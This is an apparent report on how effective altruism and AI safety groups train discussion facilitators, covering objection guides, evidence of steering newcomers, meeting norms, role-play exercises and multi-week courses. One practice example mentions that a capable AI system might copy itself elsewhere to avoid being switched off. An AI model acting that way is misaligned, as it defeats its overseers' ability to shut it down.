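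*AI Safety Arguments* turns such a list into an interactive guide. Each of its five chapters opens with an argument, such as that AI systems do not always do what people want, and readers say whether they agree. Those who disagree choose the objection closest to their own and go to a separate article with possible counterarguments. The guide was meant for AI researchers, but other people could follow it too. Facilitators can use it to learn which objections are likely to come up, but readers who agree too quickly have less reason to look at any of them.

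The lists vary a lot in how fairly they treat opposing views. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, follows each sceptical claim with a rebuttal in *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*. Its reply to the claim that there will be a long time to prepare is that progress has been rapid and that powerful AI is "inevitable at some point". Progress has been rapid, but "inevitable" is a much stronger claim, and a facilitator who reads out the reply presents both claims to the group.

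Effective altruism's own website has responded to objections more gently. The introduction to its *Frequently asked questions and common objections* (2016) acknowledged that many of the objections captured important points, and the page linked to critics' own writing where possible so that readers could check whether it had represented them fairly. The newer *Frequent questions & honest objections* says that comparing the harm of malaria with the harm of factory farming is hard, and that researchers are still developing better tools for it. A facilitator can give the same answer without claiming to have settled the question.

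Supporters of an idea tend to write down the objections they know how to answer, so organisers should ideally collect objections from people who hold them. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* consists mostly of direct quotations from interviews with sceptics inside the effective altruism movement. When the interviewer shortened a long answer, the interviewee had to approve the summary. The interviewer did not count how often each argument came up, so the length of an entry does not show how common the argument is. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* draws on a survey that asked people whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and why. It sorts the reasons of those who disagreed into recurring themes. A student group could take objections from both sources and let participants write the replies.

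Even a fair reply to an objection can do harm if the facilitator gives it too early. According to *Facilitation tips*, a facilitator who answers every point ends up talking too much, and should ask the others to respond first. If they answer the objection well, the facilitator doesn't need to use the guide's prepared reply.

### Do these materials steer newcomers?

Critics of student groups argue that some of these discussions are only presented as open. The best written evidence is in *Running Program Sessions*. The guide is unlikely to be one eccentric group's work, because a passage of its general advice appears almost word for word in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What’s the point of the Introduction to Effective Altruism Program?*

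Its first week uses the example of James Orbinski, a doctor who had to choose which patients to treat when there were far too many casualties. The facilitator asks how fair it is to say that "we" are in a similar moral situation. That is an open question, but the guide breaks it down into four smaller ones and prints the answers:

- Are we in a position to help many others? "Yes."
- Can we help only a few of them? "Yes."
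- Does helping some therefore come at the expense of others? "Yes", because resources are limited.
- Should we prioritise in the way Orbinski did? "Yes!"

The first three answers are mostly matters of fact, but the fourth is a moral conclusion that a thoughtful person could reject while accepting the others. For example, they might believe that people owe more to their families and neighbours than to strangers. Orbinski did not have to choose between those groups when he treated his patients. The guide has no note on how to respond to someone who holds such a view.

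A question in week 3 is slanted the same way, though no answer is printed with it. Participants consider how likely it is that society fails to show moral concern to beings that deserve it. Those who think it likely are asked how to balance this concern against wasting effort on things that do not matter morally, while those who think it unlikely are asked whether it isn't "suspicious" that they happen to live in the first generation to get morality right. The challenge to the second group is reasonable, but the first group is not asked to defend its view.

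Much in the same guide counters this. When everyone agrees, the facilitator asks why the group might be wrong. Facilitators should make clear whether they are explaining a central idea of effective altruism, reporting what some people believe, playing devil's advocate or giving their own opinion. Week 4 covers longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well should be a key concern for anyone who wants to help people. It begins with a disclaimer that effective altruism "definitely doesn't have the answers" on this topic, and participants discuss the best arguments against the view. But for those arguments the guide refers the facilitator to a paper by two philosophers who defend longtermism, because it both presents the objections and answers them. A facilitator who prepares from that paper alone will learn each objection as defenders of longtermism present it, along with their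 reply.

The printed answers would do little harm if a facilitator treated them as notes on how the argument runs, but an inexperienced facilitator could take them as the conclusions the group has to reach. Replacing "Yes!" with the best reason on each side would help both kinds of facilitator.

Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group who had facilitated its introductory fellowship, published *University EA Groups Need Fixing* in 2023 after leaving the movement. He describes a typical course in which the seventh week is for participants' own opinions, but the facilitator responds to anyone who speaks against effective altruism by lecturing for a few minutes in its defence. He admits that he is exaggerating, but thinks the description is close, especially when the facilitator is new and excited.

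In the last week, Banerjee asked five participants what they considered the world's most pressing problem. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. The two who chose AI safety had no background in AI. Banerjee now thinks he should have helped them examine their reasoning. Instead he encouraged them to apply for conferences and advanced fellowships, and he did not follow up with the other three.

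Several readers disagreed with his interpretation. One replied that two out of five was not strong evidence of groupthink, and that a better test was whether people could explain their reasons in their own words or just repeated phrases they had heard. Another asked whether someone needs a background in climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. Banerjee had already warned that he probably overestimated facilitators' influence, since the people who stay may have had similar views from the start. But another reader described an almost identical experience at a different university, where organisers were unwilling to engage with criticism of AI safety.

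The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team, commenting on Banerjee's post in a personal capacity, shared the worry. When the team interviews organisers who want its support, it presents them with counterarguments. Roughly the most common reason for turning a group down was that its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments.

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* describes a different failure. Its writer, a student who had stayed away from the local group, writes about a friend whose facilitators invited criticism in the first session. When the friend offered some, they thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and built the following sessions on the claims he had doubted. The story is second-hand, but the problem is easy to recognise, and inviting disagreement more often would not fix it. *Running Program Sessions* offers a partial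 remedy in which the facilitator notes what the group is stuck on, moves on, and suggests that people look into it before the next meeting, though someone then has to remember to bring it up again.

The writer's larger concern is that people who find flaws in arguments leave when nobody takes their objections seriously, while people who accept the ideas quickly go on to run the next group. If so, an end-of-course survey would miss much of the damage.

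According to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, participants in AI safety reading groups may defer to the readings or the facilitator. Some skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without being able to say why. AI Safety USC, a student group, wants participants in its fellowship to develop their own views instead of deferring to others.

More varied readings might help. The post *Avoiding groupthink in intro fellowships and diversifying* argued for a broader range of ideas in introductory courses, but one reader replied that every extra required text makes people less likely to finish the course or do the core reading. Changing the questions adds no reading time. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* suggests opening a discussion by asking someone to summarise the argument, then checking whether participants can make a strong case for it or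 against it. It also recommends that facilitators invite disagreement but offer some pushback on bad ideas. That should apply equally to bad arguments for taking AI risk seriously, which facilitators who share the conclusion may find harder to notice.

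## Written advice on preparing and running a discussion

Even a well-worded question can be met with silence or a five-minute answer, so organisers write general advice that applies in any week. In January 2021, McCurdy gave the facilitators of EA Virtual Programs ten tips, based on the problems and solutions that experienced facilitators had mentioned most often in a survey. In *How I facilitate*, a longer post on BlueDot Impact's blog, Chris, a doctor and former management consultant, describes how he runs his biosecurity groups. Little of his advice is specific to biosecurity.

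All of this advice comes from practitioners' experience. McCurdy does not report how many people answered the survey, and Chris writes about groups he ran himself. Neither compared groups whose facilitators followed the advice with groups whose facilitators did not.

### Before the meeting

Chris starts by messaging the group two days before the session. He reminds participants to finish the readings and exercises, and asks which exercise each is preparing, so that someone can switch if they have all picked the same one. His sample message mentions "tomorrow's session", so facilitators who send it two days ahead would need to change that wording.

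He then skims the session plan before opening the readings, so he knows what participants will have to do with each text. He makes notes in his own copy of the plan as he reads, because he tends to forget what fascinated him most the first time through. He later moves the best quotations and questions into the group's shared document.

Chris also writes his own answers to the exercises, which he finds makes it much easier to challenge a participant constructively than judging a response without preparation. In an alignment course, for example, a facilitator who has already decided why a system learned the wrong goal can ask about the weak step in someone's explanation. However, the facilitator may steer everyone towards the prepared answer. Chris puts the word "correct" in quotation marks when he recommends writing answers in advance, and he revises his own after the session.

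The Centre for Effective Altruism focuses more on the conversation itself. It advises facilitators to think in advance about where they want the conversation to go and which "rabbit holes" could take up too much time. *Running Program Sessions* adds the smaller jobs of looking up any definitions the facilitator is unsure of and deciding what to try differently after last week.

The organisers of AI Safety, Ethics and Society, another online course, ask facilitators to spend about three hours a week, on top of a 90-minute meeting, keeping up with the content, reporting attendance and following up with participants. BlueDot earlier gave the same estimate, but assumed that facilitators were only refreshing their knowledge of the curriculum, so someone reading the texts for the first time will probably need longer. A facilitator short of time should probably still write brief answers to the main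 exercise, because they are hard to improvise.

Facilitators need to prepare differently for groups that read during the meeting. According to *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, an organiser named Sam wrote a guide for facilitators at Harvard and MIT with suggested discussion times, points to raise, and advice on which readings to cut if necessary. If some people read especially slowly, the facilitator may have to start the discussion before they finish and encourage them to look at the core readings before future meetings.

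Chris joins the call five minutes early and invites participants to do the same, so that they can chat and he can fix any technical problems, which he still has after many Zoom calls.

### Norms for the first meeting

Chris mainly advises facilitators to make deliberate choices about how to run the group and to explain them at the start. He finds that participants accept rules more readily when they understand how the rules will help and know the facilitator wants them to learn as much as possible. He presents his own rules as defaults that have worked in earlier groups and offers to adjust any that do not suit the current one.

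Before any of that, he makes sure everyone can use the course website, shared documents and calendar invitations. Participants have told him in the third session that they did not know how to get into the website, so they had presumably been missing material until then.

He asks people to keep their cameras on and, less conventionally, their microphones unmuted, so that they can respond to each other immediately. He mutes anyone with disruptive background noise, and if a group has trouble with echo, everyone stays muted by default. Participants raise a virtual hand to speak and he calls on them roughly in order, but he warns them that he will sometimes let someone who has not yet spoken go first. Groups that manage turn-taking well can skip raising hands. He says this works best when the connection has little delay. With a longer delay, two people can easily start talking before either hears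 the other.

*Running Program Sessions* generally recommends raised hands for groups of more than four participants. It links to *Discussion Norms*, a document for participants in an online fellowship, which divides the raised hand into three signals that people type into the chat:

- "hand" means that the person wants to discuss a new point
- "finger" means that they want to comment on the current point
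- "fist" means that they are confused or want a term explained

With a single signal, the facilitator cannot tell whether the next speaker will continue the current discussion or end it. Having three signals lets the facilitator take comments on the current point first and clear up confusion before it spreads. However, everyone has to remember what each signal means, and the organisers described the system as a trial.

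The rest of *Discussion Norms* covers how to disagree, and draws largely on guidelines by the philosopher David Chalmers. Participants should object to claims rather than to people, and phrase objections so that a reply is possible. They should try to find out what difference in outlook or assumptions caused the disagreement, rather than convince everyone that they are right.

Norms are easier to follow among people who know each other a little. *Running Program Sessions* suggests spending at least 20 minutes on getting to know each other in each of the first two meetings, and up to 40 in the first, which is almost half of a 90-minute meeting. Its reasoning is that people who feel comfortable take part more and may be more likely to stay involved after the programme. *Community building lessons from ten years of facilitation*, whose writer estimates having facilitated for more than 1,000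 hours, says that everyone who joins a new group has unspoken questions about it, such as whether the others will like them.

Online groups now also need a rule about AI note-takers. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Internet Connectivity Participation Requirements* bans them because they record names and conversations without the other participants' consent. If one tries to join a call, the facilitator removes it. People who worry about a transcript may also be less willing to voice opinions they are unsure of.

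### Participants who have not prepared

Chris used to let unprepared participants listen silently, but he found this disruptive and now asks them to reschedule. He does not say how it was disruptive. Much of the work in BlueDot's meetings happens in pairs, so a participant with nothing to contribute may leave their partner with nobody to work with.

Chris explains the new policy in the first session as a ranking of what he would like people to do:

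1. Read the main and optional texts and think about the exercises at length.
2. Read the main texts and spend 15 to 30 minutes on the exercises, enough to explain their part to a partner, probably from notes.
3. Reschedule before the session.
4. Admit at the start of the session that they have not prepared, and then reschedule.

The second option is fairly easy to meet, so the policy does not exclude people who had a busy week but did the essentials. The reminder two days before gives everyone else a chance to move to another session. At the meeting, participants first spend a few minutes silently updating the shared document. Chris then asks whether anyone has not prepared. He kindly asks those people to reschedule and to message him about what got in the way and whether BlueDot could change anything to help. If several people give the same reason, such as a reading that took twice as long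 as expected, the organisers learn that part of the course may need changing.

Chris does not report how many people he has sent away or whether they came prepared afterwards. The policy also relies on participants admitting that they are unprepared. Someone who expects to be asked to leave has a reason to keep quiet, and may then reach the paired exercise with nothing to say.

It also relies on there being another session to attend. BlueDot Impact runs many biosecurity groups across time zones, so a participant who misses one may find another that week. A student society with one cohort has no other session to offer, so the participant would miss the discussion. Rescheduling is also harder on BlueDot's six-day version of the course, where a reminder two days ahead would go out before participants had finished the previous day's work.

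A small group can avoid the problem of unprepared participants by assigning no homework, as MIT's MAIA did in its summer reading group, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). A group that does assign reading can explain how preparing helps the other participants. In the syllabus for *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, the Centre for Effective Altruism asks participants to prepare for 2 to 2.5 hours per session, partly to give the others a better experience.

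### Silence and quiet participants

McCurdy advises facilitators to be comfortable with silences, because people sometimes take a while to speak up. New facilitators may find this hard because they have thought about the question beforehand, while participants have just heard it. A pause that feels like failure to the facilitator may be time participants are using to think. If the facilitator fills it with an answer, participants also learn that they can wait instead of answering.

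If the whole group stays quiet, McCurdy suggests having everyone answer in turn. That way, nobody has to decide whether their thought is worth interrupting for. At one minute each, a group of eight needs eight minutes, so this works best with a question that people can answer briefly and differently. If the conversation is slow every week, the facilitator can share the discussion questions ahead of time so that people can think about what they want to say.

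One silent person in a talkative group needs more care. McCurdy recommends watching the person's face for signs that they want to speak, then asking them directly whether they have something to add. This is a good reason for the rule about cameras, because a facilitator cannot see those signs when the camera is off. The Centre for Effective Altruism warns participants that the facilitator will invite them to speak if they have not shared their thoughts, so the invitation should be less of a surprise.

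Facilitators can listen in on breakout rooms to find something specific to ask participants about later. Chris tells participants beforehand that he will move between the rooms with his microphone muted and that they need not acknowledge him, because they might otherwise stop talking to each other and start reporting to him. He visits each room briefly to check that everyone has started, then stays longer where the discussion is interesting. If a facilitator hears a quiet participant make a good point to a partner, they can later ask that participant to repeat it to the group, which is easier for the participant than answering a new question.

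### People who talk too much

Three of McCurdy's tips deal with people who talk too much or interrupt, and all three avoid public criticism. When the same few people keep talking, the facilitator asks whether anyone who has spoken less would like to add something. When one person keeps interrupting, the facilitator asks the whole group to let others finish. If someone continues to dominate, the facilitator talks to them after the meeting, thanks them for their contributions and gently explains that everyone needs a chance to speak. People enthusiastic about the subject may not have noticed how much they were talking, and a private conversation lets them change without embarrassment.

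These remedies do little once an answer is already too long. After one or two minutes, Chris raises his virtual hand to signal that the speaker should finish within two sentences or 30 seconds, whichever is shorter. If they carry on, he steps in, briefly summarises their point and passes to the next person. In *Discussion Norms*, the facilitator uses a raised hand in much the same way, so that the group has time for everything on the agenda.

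Eight people sharing a 15-minute discussion have less than two minutes each, so a limit of one or two minutes is reasonable. Chris explains the procedure in the first session, before anyone has gone on too long, so participants can see the raised hand as a routine signal. *Running Program Sessions* recommends repeating people's points back in the facilitator's own words, as the summary does, because it helps them feel heard. Someone who feels heard has less reason to make the point again.

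### Tangents, jargon and agreement

When a discussion goes off on a tangent, McCurdy's facilitator asks to "put a pin in this" and return to it after the discussion, so that the group has time for the week's main points. This also shows the person who raised the topic that it is worth discussing. *Running Program Sessions* is more permissive, allowing facilitators to let a group explore a tangent as long as the discussion feels "alive", the group is making progress and most participants seem to find it useful. The last condition is the easiest to misjudge, because a lively argument between two people can make a meeting feel alive even when most of the group is not finding it useful.

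McCurdy suggests that when someone uses jargon, the facilitator should ask them to define it, so that no newcomer has to admit to being lost. The speaker also knows which meaning they intended, which matters with a word like "alignment" that people use in several ways. If the speaker cannot explain the term, *Running Program Sessions* allows the facilitator to define it.

The remaining tip is to ask a group that fully agrees why someone might disagree, which helps the facilitator avoid mistaking silence for agreement. The Centre for Effective Altruism's syllabus explains to participants why disagreement is worth looking for. If doctors disagree about which of two treatments works better, they should want to find out why, because patients' lives depend on the answer.

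### Firm rules or loose suggestions

Chris sets rules and enforces them. The Centre for Effective Altruism tells facilitators that its advice is a set of suggestions, "not requirements to stress about keeping to". It adds that some groups benefit from a highly structured discussion while others prefer a free-flowing one.

The Centre's participation requirements are about as strict as Chris's rules. Participants must complete all the reading, keep their cameras on for most of a 90-minute session and not join while commuting. Those with a poor connection may have to stop attending. Someone who cannot make one or two sessions can ask to switch cohorts temporarily. The Centre is relaxed about how the conversation goes, whereas Chris has a set procedure for parts of it.

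Firm rules suit an online group of eight or more strangers who have to prepare for paired exercises, especially when they can switch to another session. Someone who is unprepared or has a poor connection directly affects their partner, and people on a video call miss many of the small signals that show who wants to speak. Looser guidance suits four or five people who already know each other and read together around a table. They can see those signals, and a student who cuts off a friend after 90 seconds may do more harm than the long answer would. A new facilitator with an unfamiliar group might start with Chris's defaults, since relaxing a rule in week 3 is easier than introducing one in response to someone's behavior.

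### Advice that nobody reads

Some facilitators may not read the written advice they receive. After the main training session in 2021, McCurdy asked how to improve the training and received 70 responses. Four of them asked for a write-up much like the document the organisers had already sent to facilitators. McCurdy concluded that these people had not read it, or that the organisers had not explained well enough what it was and why it mattered. More facilitators may have ignored the document, since those who did had no particular reason to mention it.

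McCurdy had expected this and repeated some of the document's contents in the presentation. When asked for the least valuable part of the training, 7 of 56 respondents complained that the presentation was not interactive, was too obvious or repeated the document. McCurdy decided to shorten the presentation and make it more interactive but keep the repetition, because boring some facilitators seemed less bad than having others miss the advice.

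## Mock discussions in training sessions

Facilitators may have read that quiet participants need a direct invitation to speak, but they can still miss the chance to give one while someone else is talking. To let trainees practice this, McCurdy spent half of the mandatory training session for EA Virtual Programs on mock discussions. The trainees were preparing to lead an introductory course, an in-depth course or a reading group on *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord about threats to humanity's survival.

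### The exercise step by step

The session took place on Zoom. The half without mock discussions included a talk with slides, a five-minute break and small meetings of facilitators from the same programme. The talk covered common pitfalls, repeated parts of the written advice and discussed effective altruism's relation to other movements. For the mock discussions, trainees went into breakout rooms and repeated the same cycle:

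1. The room takes a discussion topic, with a short script that suggests what people might say.
2. One trainee facilitates. The others each play a particular type of person who sometimes turns up in discussions.
3. They talk for four or five minutes while the trainee deals with whatever the players do.
4. Everyone drops their roles for a debrief of three or four minutes about what the trainee did well or could change.
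5. Another trainee takes over as facilitator.

Each turn takes eight minutes, so a room of four needs 32 minutes for everyone to facilitate once, and a room of six needs 48. An organiser with only half an hour needs rooms of three or fewer, or some trainees will only play participants.

The organiser also needs a set of characters. Several of McCurdy's ten written tips describe one, such as the person who keeps interrupting or never talks. The organiser could make the silent character more specific by drawing on the final survey of the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals. About 11% of the participants who answered felt only "kind of" able to contribute to discussions, and about 2% felt unable to. Some thought they knew less than the others or were more junior, some had no strong opinion on the week's topic, and some struggled with the language. Someone without an opinion may need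 an easier question, while someone working in a second language may just need the question in writing and a little more time. The trainee can't practise telling these cases apart if the role card says only "you are quiet".

### A sample round

In this invented example, four trainees discuss whether companies should be free to publish the weights of their most capable AI models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.) Maya facilitates, and the other three play roles assigned on cards. Tom talks at length, Elena uses technical terms without explaining them, and Sam has an opinion but assumes that everyone else knows more.

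Maya reads out the question and waits. Tom says that publishing is good because outside researchers can study the models, then moves on to the history of free software. After 40 seconds Maya interrupts, sums up his point as "outsiders find problems the company misses", and asks who sees it differently. Elena says it depends on the offence-defence balance. Maya asks what that means. Elena explains that the same model can help people break into computer systems and help others protect them, so the question is who gains more. Tom starts again. Maya asks him to wait and asks Sam what he would want to know before deciding. Sam says he would want to know whether a company could undo the decision, since it can withdraw a product but not weights that people have already copied. Maya asks Tom whether that changes his view, and the four minutes are over.

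In the debrief, Maya says she was pleased to have stopped Tom but was so busy with him that she forgot about Sam. Sam says he unmuted himself twice and gave up both times. Tom found the interruption easy to accept because Maya had summarised his point first. Elena says that "What does that mean?" sounded a little like a test, and suggests asking her to explain the term for anyone who doesn't know it. Everyone thinks the question to Sam worked because he could answer it without being an expert. Tom then takes over as facilitator, and the others swap cards.

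Maya could have learned about Sam's two attempts from a recording of her performance only if the camera had caught them. In a real cohort, Sam would probably never have mentioned them.

### What trainees thought of it

McCurdy asked facilitators which part of the mandatory session was most valuable, and 80 of the 82 who responded chose the role-play and its debrief. The other two chose the part of the talk about common pitfalls. If all of the roughly 100 facilitators attended, the response rate was about 80%, which is high for this kind of survey.

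Trainees' views varied more on which part was least valuable. Of the 56 who responded, 18 said that everything was valuable or that the question did not apply, 13 picked the talk on effective altruism and other movements, four picked the meetings by programme, and three picked the break.

The result is clear evidence that trainees preferred practising to listening, but not that they ran better meetings afterwards. McCurdy asked about the training itself and does not report comparing the later cohorts of people who had practised with those of people who had not. Trainees may also have liked the exercise partly because it was sociable. In the smaller optional sessions, two of 20 respondents and one of six said the most valuable part was meeting or feeling connected to other facilitators. The answers also don't separate the role-play from the debrief, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

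*What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*, by Saeri and Noetel, describes a 2023 course in which trainees had longer practice turns and answered another survey three months later.

Of the 70 suggestions for improving McCurdy's session, ten were for more time on the role-play, though it is unclear whether this meant longer discussions or more turns. Four others were for a shorter talk, which would have freed time for either.

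The balance between discussion and debrief was easier to fix. In the first round, rooms had five minutes to discuss and three to debrief, and four people said the debrief was too short. McCurdy changed it to four minutes each for the second round and did not get the complaint again. Four complaints are weak evidence for a rule, but the change added no time, and McCurdy decided to keep it.

Another four people had trouble with the scripts. They wanted the jargon explained or more examples of what to say, and found the topics too hard to improvise on. McCurdy planned to add examples and to make it clearer that trainees could depart from the script and stop well before five minutes. An AI safety group is likely to have more of this trouble, because a trainee who has to invent opinions about how neural networks represent concepts will be thinking about neural networks and may hardly notice who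 is speaking. Trainees can pay more attention to facilitating when the questions are ones that anyone can answer after a sentence of explanation, like the one about weights.

A trainee who gets only one turn can't use the advice from the debrief until the first real meeting. Show Me Excellence's *Facilitator Practice Guide*, from Missouri's state government, therefore has each trainee facilitate the same topic twice. Each turn lasts seven minutes, after which the observers spend one minute writing on a worksheet and two discussing what they wrote. They use the same sheet for both turns, so they can see whether the second went better. This takes 20 minutes per trainee, or 80 for a group of four. A group with less time could have each trainee repeat only the minute that went wrong.

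### Practising answers to objections

McCurdy highly recommended that facilitators of the introductory course attend the optional session on common objections to effective altruism. In each small group, one person played a participant with an objection, and the others had to respond.

This reverses the arrangement in the mandatory session, where one facilitator faces several difficult participants. Everyone gets a lot of practice at wording a reply, but less at letting the rest of the group respond first. A trainer could add practice at holding back by naming one responder as facilitator and forbidding them to answer the objection.

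Only 18 people suggested improvements. Three wanted more structure, and three wanted a "meta-moderator" to run the practice group itself. Two asked for more guidance on playing devil's advocate. That role is harder than it looks, because a person who has never believed an objection may not know what its supporters would say next. For example, a devil's advocate might argue that people can always switch off a dangerous AI system, and the responders might reply that a capable system could copy itself elsewhere, or that a business might depend on it too much to switch it off. Someone who really holds the view might then ask for evidence that a system has ever copied itself, or point out that businesses do shut down faulty machinery. A devil's advocate who knows only the first argument gives in at this point, and the trainees come away thinking that the objection is weak.

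Opinions about length were the opposite of those in the mandatory session. Two people wanted shorter rounds or more breakout rooms, and when asked about the least valuable part, two of nine respondents said discussions ran long. McCurdy considered a single breakout session next time, in which groups would cover as many questions as they liked, with a meta-moderator where possible and more instructions for the devil's advocate.

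### Judging filmed examples

In another optional session, trainees watched four two-minute videos in which McCurdy and several colleagues acted out possible ways to handle common situations. After each video, trainees discussed in breakout rooms what the facilitator had done well and what could have gone better. They took turns moderating, which gave them practice with a real discussion, while one person in each room took notes in a shared document.

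Three of six respondents named analysing the videos as the most valuable part. Of the four who suggested improvements, two wanted better actors or more realistic discussions, one wanted more time to talk, and one wanted a video in which a sensitive issue comes up. A commenter on McCurdy's post thought the acting was great. The suggestions are useful as ideas, but with so few responses they are weak evidence of what most facilitators would want.

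McCurdy originally planned to use clips of real discussions, which would have solved the problem of realism. But the organisers wanted to share the materials publicly, and the people in the clips had a right to privacy. An organisation that records its meetings could ask participants for permission to show clips only to future facilitators, although people may speak less freely if they know trainees will study the recording.

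The request for a sensitive issue is worth taking up because written advice on handling such issues is hard to apply. *Facilitation tips*, the page where the Centre for Effective Altruism keeps McCurdy's materials, warns that people who feel uncomfortable are unlikely to say so, and suggests that it can help to move the discussion on even when the facilitator is unsure whether anyone is upset. A facilitator who follows this too readily will cut off honest disagreement, which AI safety courses need. If trainees watch the same two minutes of a mock discussion and disagree about when they would have stepped in, they will at least learn that their judgments differ.

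Training can also combine watching with practice. Public Agenda's *Facilitation Challenges and Interventions* (2017), a training guide for people who lead public dialogues, uses filmed examples and role-play cards in one session of three to five hours. Trainees explore techniques for difficult situations and practise facilitating a dialogue. McCurdy's training put role-play in a mandatory session and videos in an optional one. EA Virtual Programs later trained its facilitators with the mandatory session alone, so its organisers apparently gave the mock discussions priority over the videos.

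### The 2021 workshop for AI safety facilitators

Before its summer 2021 round, AGI Safety Fundamentals offered the 28 facilitators a one-hour workshop, where they learned about and discussed good practice, then role-played facilitating a discussion that had become difficult.

An hour leaves little time for each person. If half of it went on role-play, as in McCurdy's session, there would have been time for a few minutes of instructions and three eight-minute turns, so one trainee in a group of four would not have had a turn.

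The facilitators also varied in experience, from those who had never facilitated to those who had done so a lot. Mixed rooms would have made sense, because the beginners probably had the most to gain from taking a turn and the experienced people had the most to contribute to a debrief. The organisers did not publish attendance or feedback for the workshop, but after the round they wanted better training, which suggests that they did not think an optional hour was enough.

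### What programmes offered in 2025 and 2026

Mock discussions are hard to find in recent accounts of AI safety fellowships, even where organisers promise training. ENAIS, the network behind AI Safety Collab, offered facilitator training for summer 2025 but did not explain what it would involve. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) again offers training without describing it, this time for a shorter course with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion. The training could be a mock discussion, a talk or a tour of the software.

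The same is true of the course AI Safety, Ethics and Society. Facilitators for its November 2025 round had a one-hour training session in the week before it began, the same length as the AGI Safety Fundamentals workshop four years earlier.

AIS Collab Germany, a related programme, listed better support and training for facilitators among its improvements for spring 2025. It would be hard to tell from surveys like its earlier ones whether this training helped. Participants rated their facilitators at about 4.3 out of 5 in winter 2023 and 4.1 in summer 2024, but only about 18 of 63 active participants answered the first survey and eight of 60 answered the second. With eight answers, one person giving a 5 instead of a 4 raises the average by more than a tenth of a point. The drop between the two rounds is therefore almost no evidence that facilitation got worse, and a similar rise after the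 new training would be only weak evidence that it helped.

University groups have written a lot about running fellowships but very little about rehearsing for them. *AI Safety University Organizing* collects the opinions of organisers from 13 groups on 27 topics, none of which is facilitator training. The organisers recommend printed readings, good food and smooth logistics to keep participants coming. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* gives a detailed account of Lucy and Josh's first year running a group at the University of British Columbia. It includes session plans that other groups can use but does not mention practice discussions. Only one participant from their first term wanted to facilitate in the second, fewer than they had hoped. A chance to practise might have encouraged a few more, though students can have many other reasons to decline.

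Some groups have relied on experienced facilitators instead. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, nearly all facilitators in the two groups' reading groups had some AI safety research experience. This experience helps with hard questions about the subject, but it doesn't give facilitators practice at managing a discussion, such as interrupting a friend who has talked for too long.

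Organisers may also hold mock discussions without writing about them. Half an hour of role-play before the first week is easy to leave out of a report on a whole year, so more groups may do it than the few published examples suggest.

BlueDot Impact is the most likely source of a ready-made exercise. Its facilitator training has included live group sessions, each two hours long according to AI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot Impact said in an earlier version of its terms that it might be able to invite facilitators from outside groups to these sessions. The terms from BlueDot Impact (2026) no longer include this offer, so an outside group has to run the exercises itself.

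McCurdy's materials are the simpler option for a group with an hour to spare. *Facilitation tips* still has the recorded talk, the slides, the instructions for the role-play and the session with acted examples. An organiser in the Philippines replied to McCurdy's post that they planned to share the materials with the facilitators of two upcoming online fellowships and base one training session on some of the content. A group with four facilitators could ask them to watch the talk beforehand and spend the whole hour practising. Everyone would get one turn, with almost enough time left for a second.

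### Practising with a language model

A small student group may have nobody experienced enough to lead a good debrief. The trainees who asked McCurdy for a meta-moderator seem to have noticed a similar problem. *Social Skill Training with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that, for social skills in general, practising with peers is a good substitute for expert training only if the peers are experienced. It proposes using language models as practice partners and to give tailored feedback.

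*The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, by Rountree and Gastil, proposes that organisers of public deliberation use AI to simulate whole discussions, with facilitator training as one of the main uses. It includes an example made with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024; current models are far more capable. But both papers propose the method for other fields, and no AI safety fellowship appears to have reported using it to train facilitators.

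Chris, the biosecurity facilitator at BlueDot Impact, says that a participant who comes extremely well prepared may have "sparred with the LLM [large language model] of their choice" about the exercises. A facilitator could use the same method to prepare for objections. A model can play a well-read sceptic for as long as the facilitator likes, whereas McCurdy's devil's advocates found it difficult to keep up the role. The facilitator can also try several replies without taking up anyone else's time.

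A typed conversation is a poorer rehearsal for the rest of a facilitator's job. The trainee can think for as long as they like before replying, nobody interrupts, and a silent participant gives no sign of wanting to speak. Voice conversations with several simulated participants could be more realistic in some of these ways, but whether the practice would carry over to a real cohort is as uncertain as it is for role-play between people. A cautious organiser might have trainees practise answering objections with a model before the session, then use the session to practise handling interruptions and silences and to debrief.

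## Training courses that last several weeks

A longer course gives trainees time to try again after a practice discussion goes badly. They read about facilitation, write down how they could apply what they read, practise, get feedback, and practise again a week later. The best-documented courses last only two weeks, which is long mainly compared with McCurdy's single session.

### The course Saeri and Noetel designed

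In early 2023, while revising AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot invited Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, two academics with long experience of teaching and facilitation, to design and deliver training for its facilitators. According to *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*, trainees met online for 90 minutes a week for two weeks and prepared with one to two hours of reading or written exercises.

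BlueDot's facilitators already knew the subject and needed help with teaching and running groups. Saeri and Noetel describe a facilitator as a guide who asks good questions, makes people feel heard, notices the group's energy, adapts to surprises and handles conflict. Experts may find some of this harder than beginners do, because they can usually correct a mistake as soon as they hear it and will be tempted to.

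Saeri and Noetel did not publish results for BlueDot's facilitators. In March 2023 they decided to offer similar training to effective altruism organisers in Australia and New Zealand, and evaluated that version. Of the 14 people who expressed interest, they invited 11, including community leaders and staff of effective altruism organisations. The weekly preparation stayed about the same, but the workshops grew to two hours. The content also had to cover more kinds of event, since these trainees ran meetups, workshops and networking evenings as well as reading groups.

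Before the course, trainees described their role, what they needed to improve as facilitators and what improving would allow them to do. Some wanted to draw out quieter people or manage dominant ones, and others wanted to notice discomfort early enough to act on it. Most were not complete beginners, so Saeri and Noetel skipped the basic material and asked trainees to reflect on events they had already run. They also added activities on group dynamics and constructive feedback, which they had not planned to focus on.

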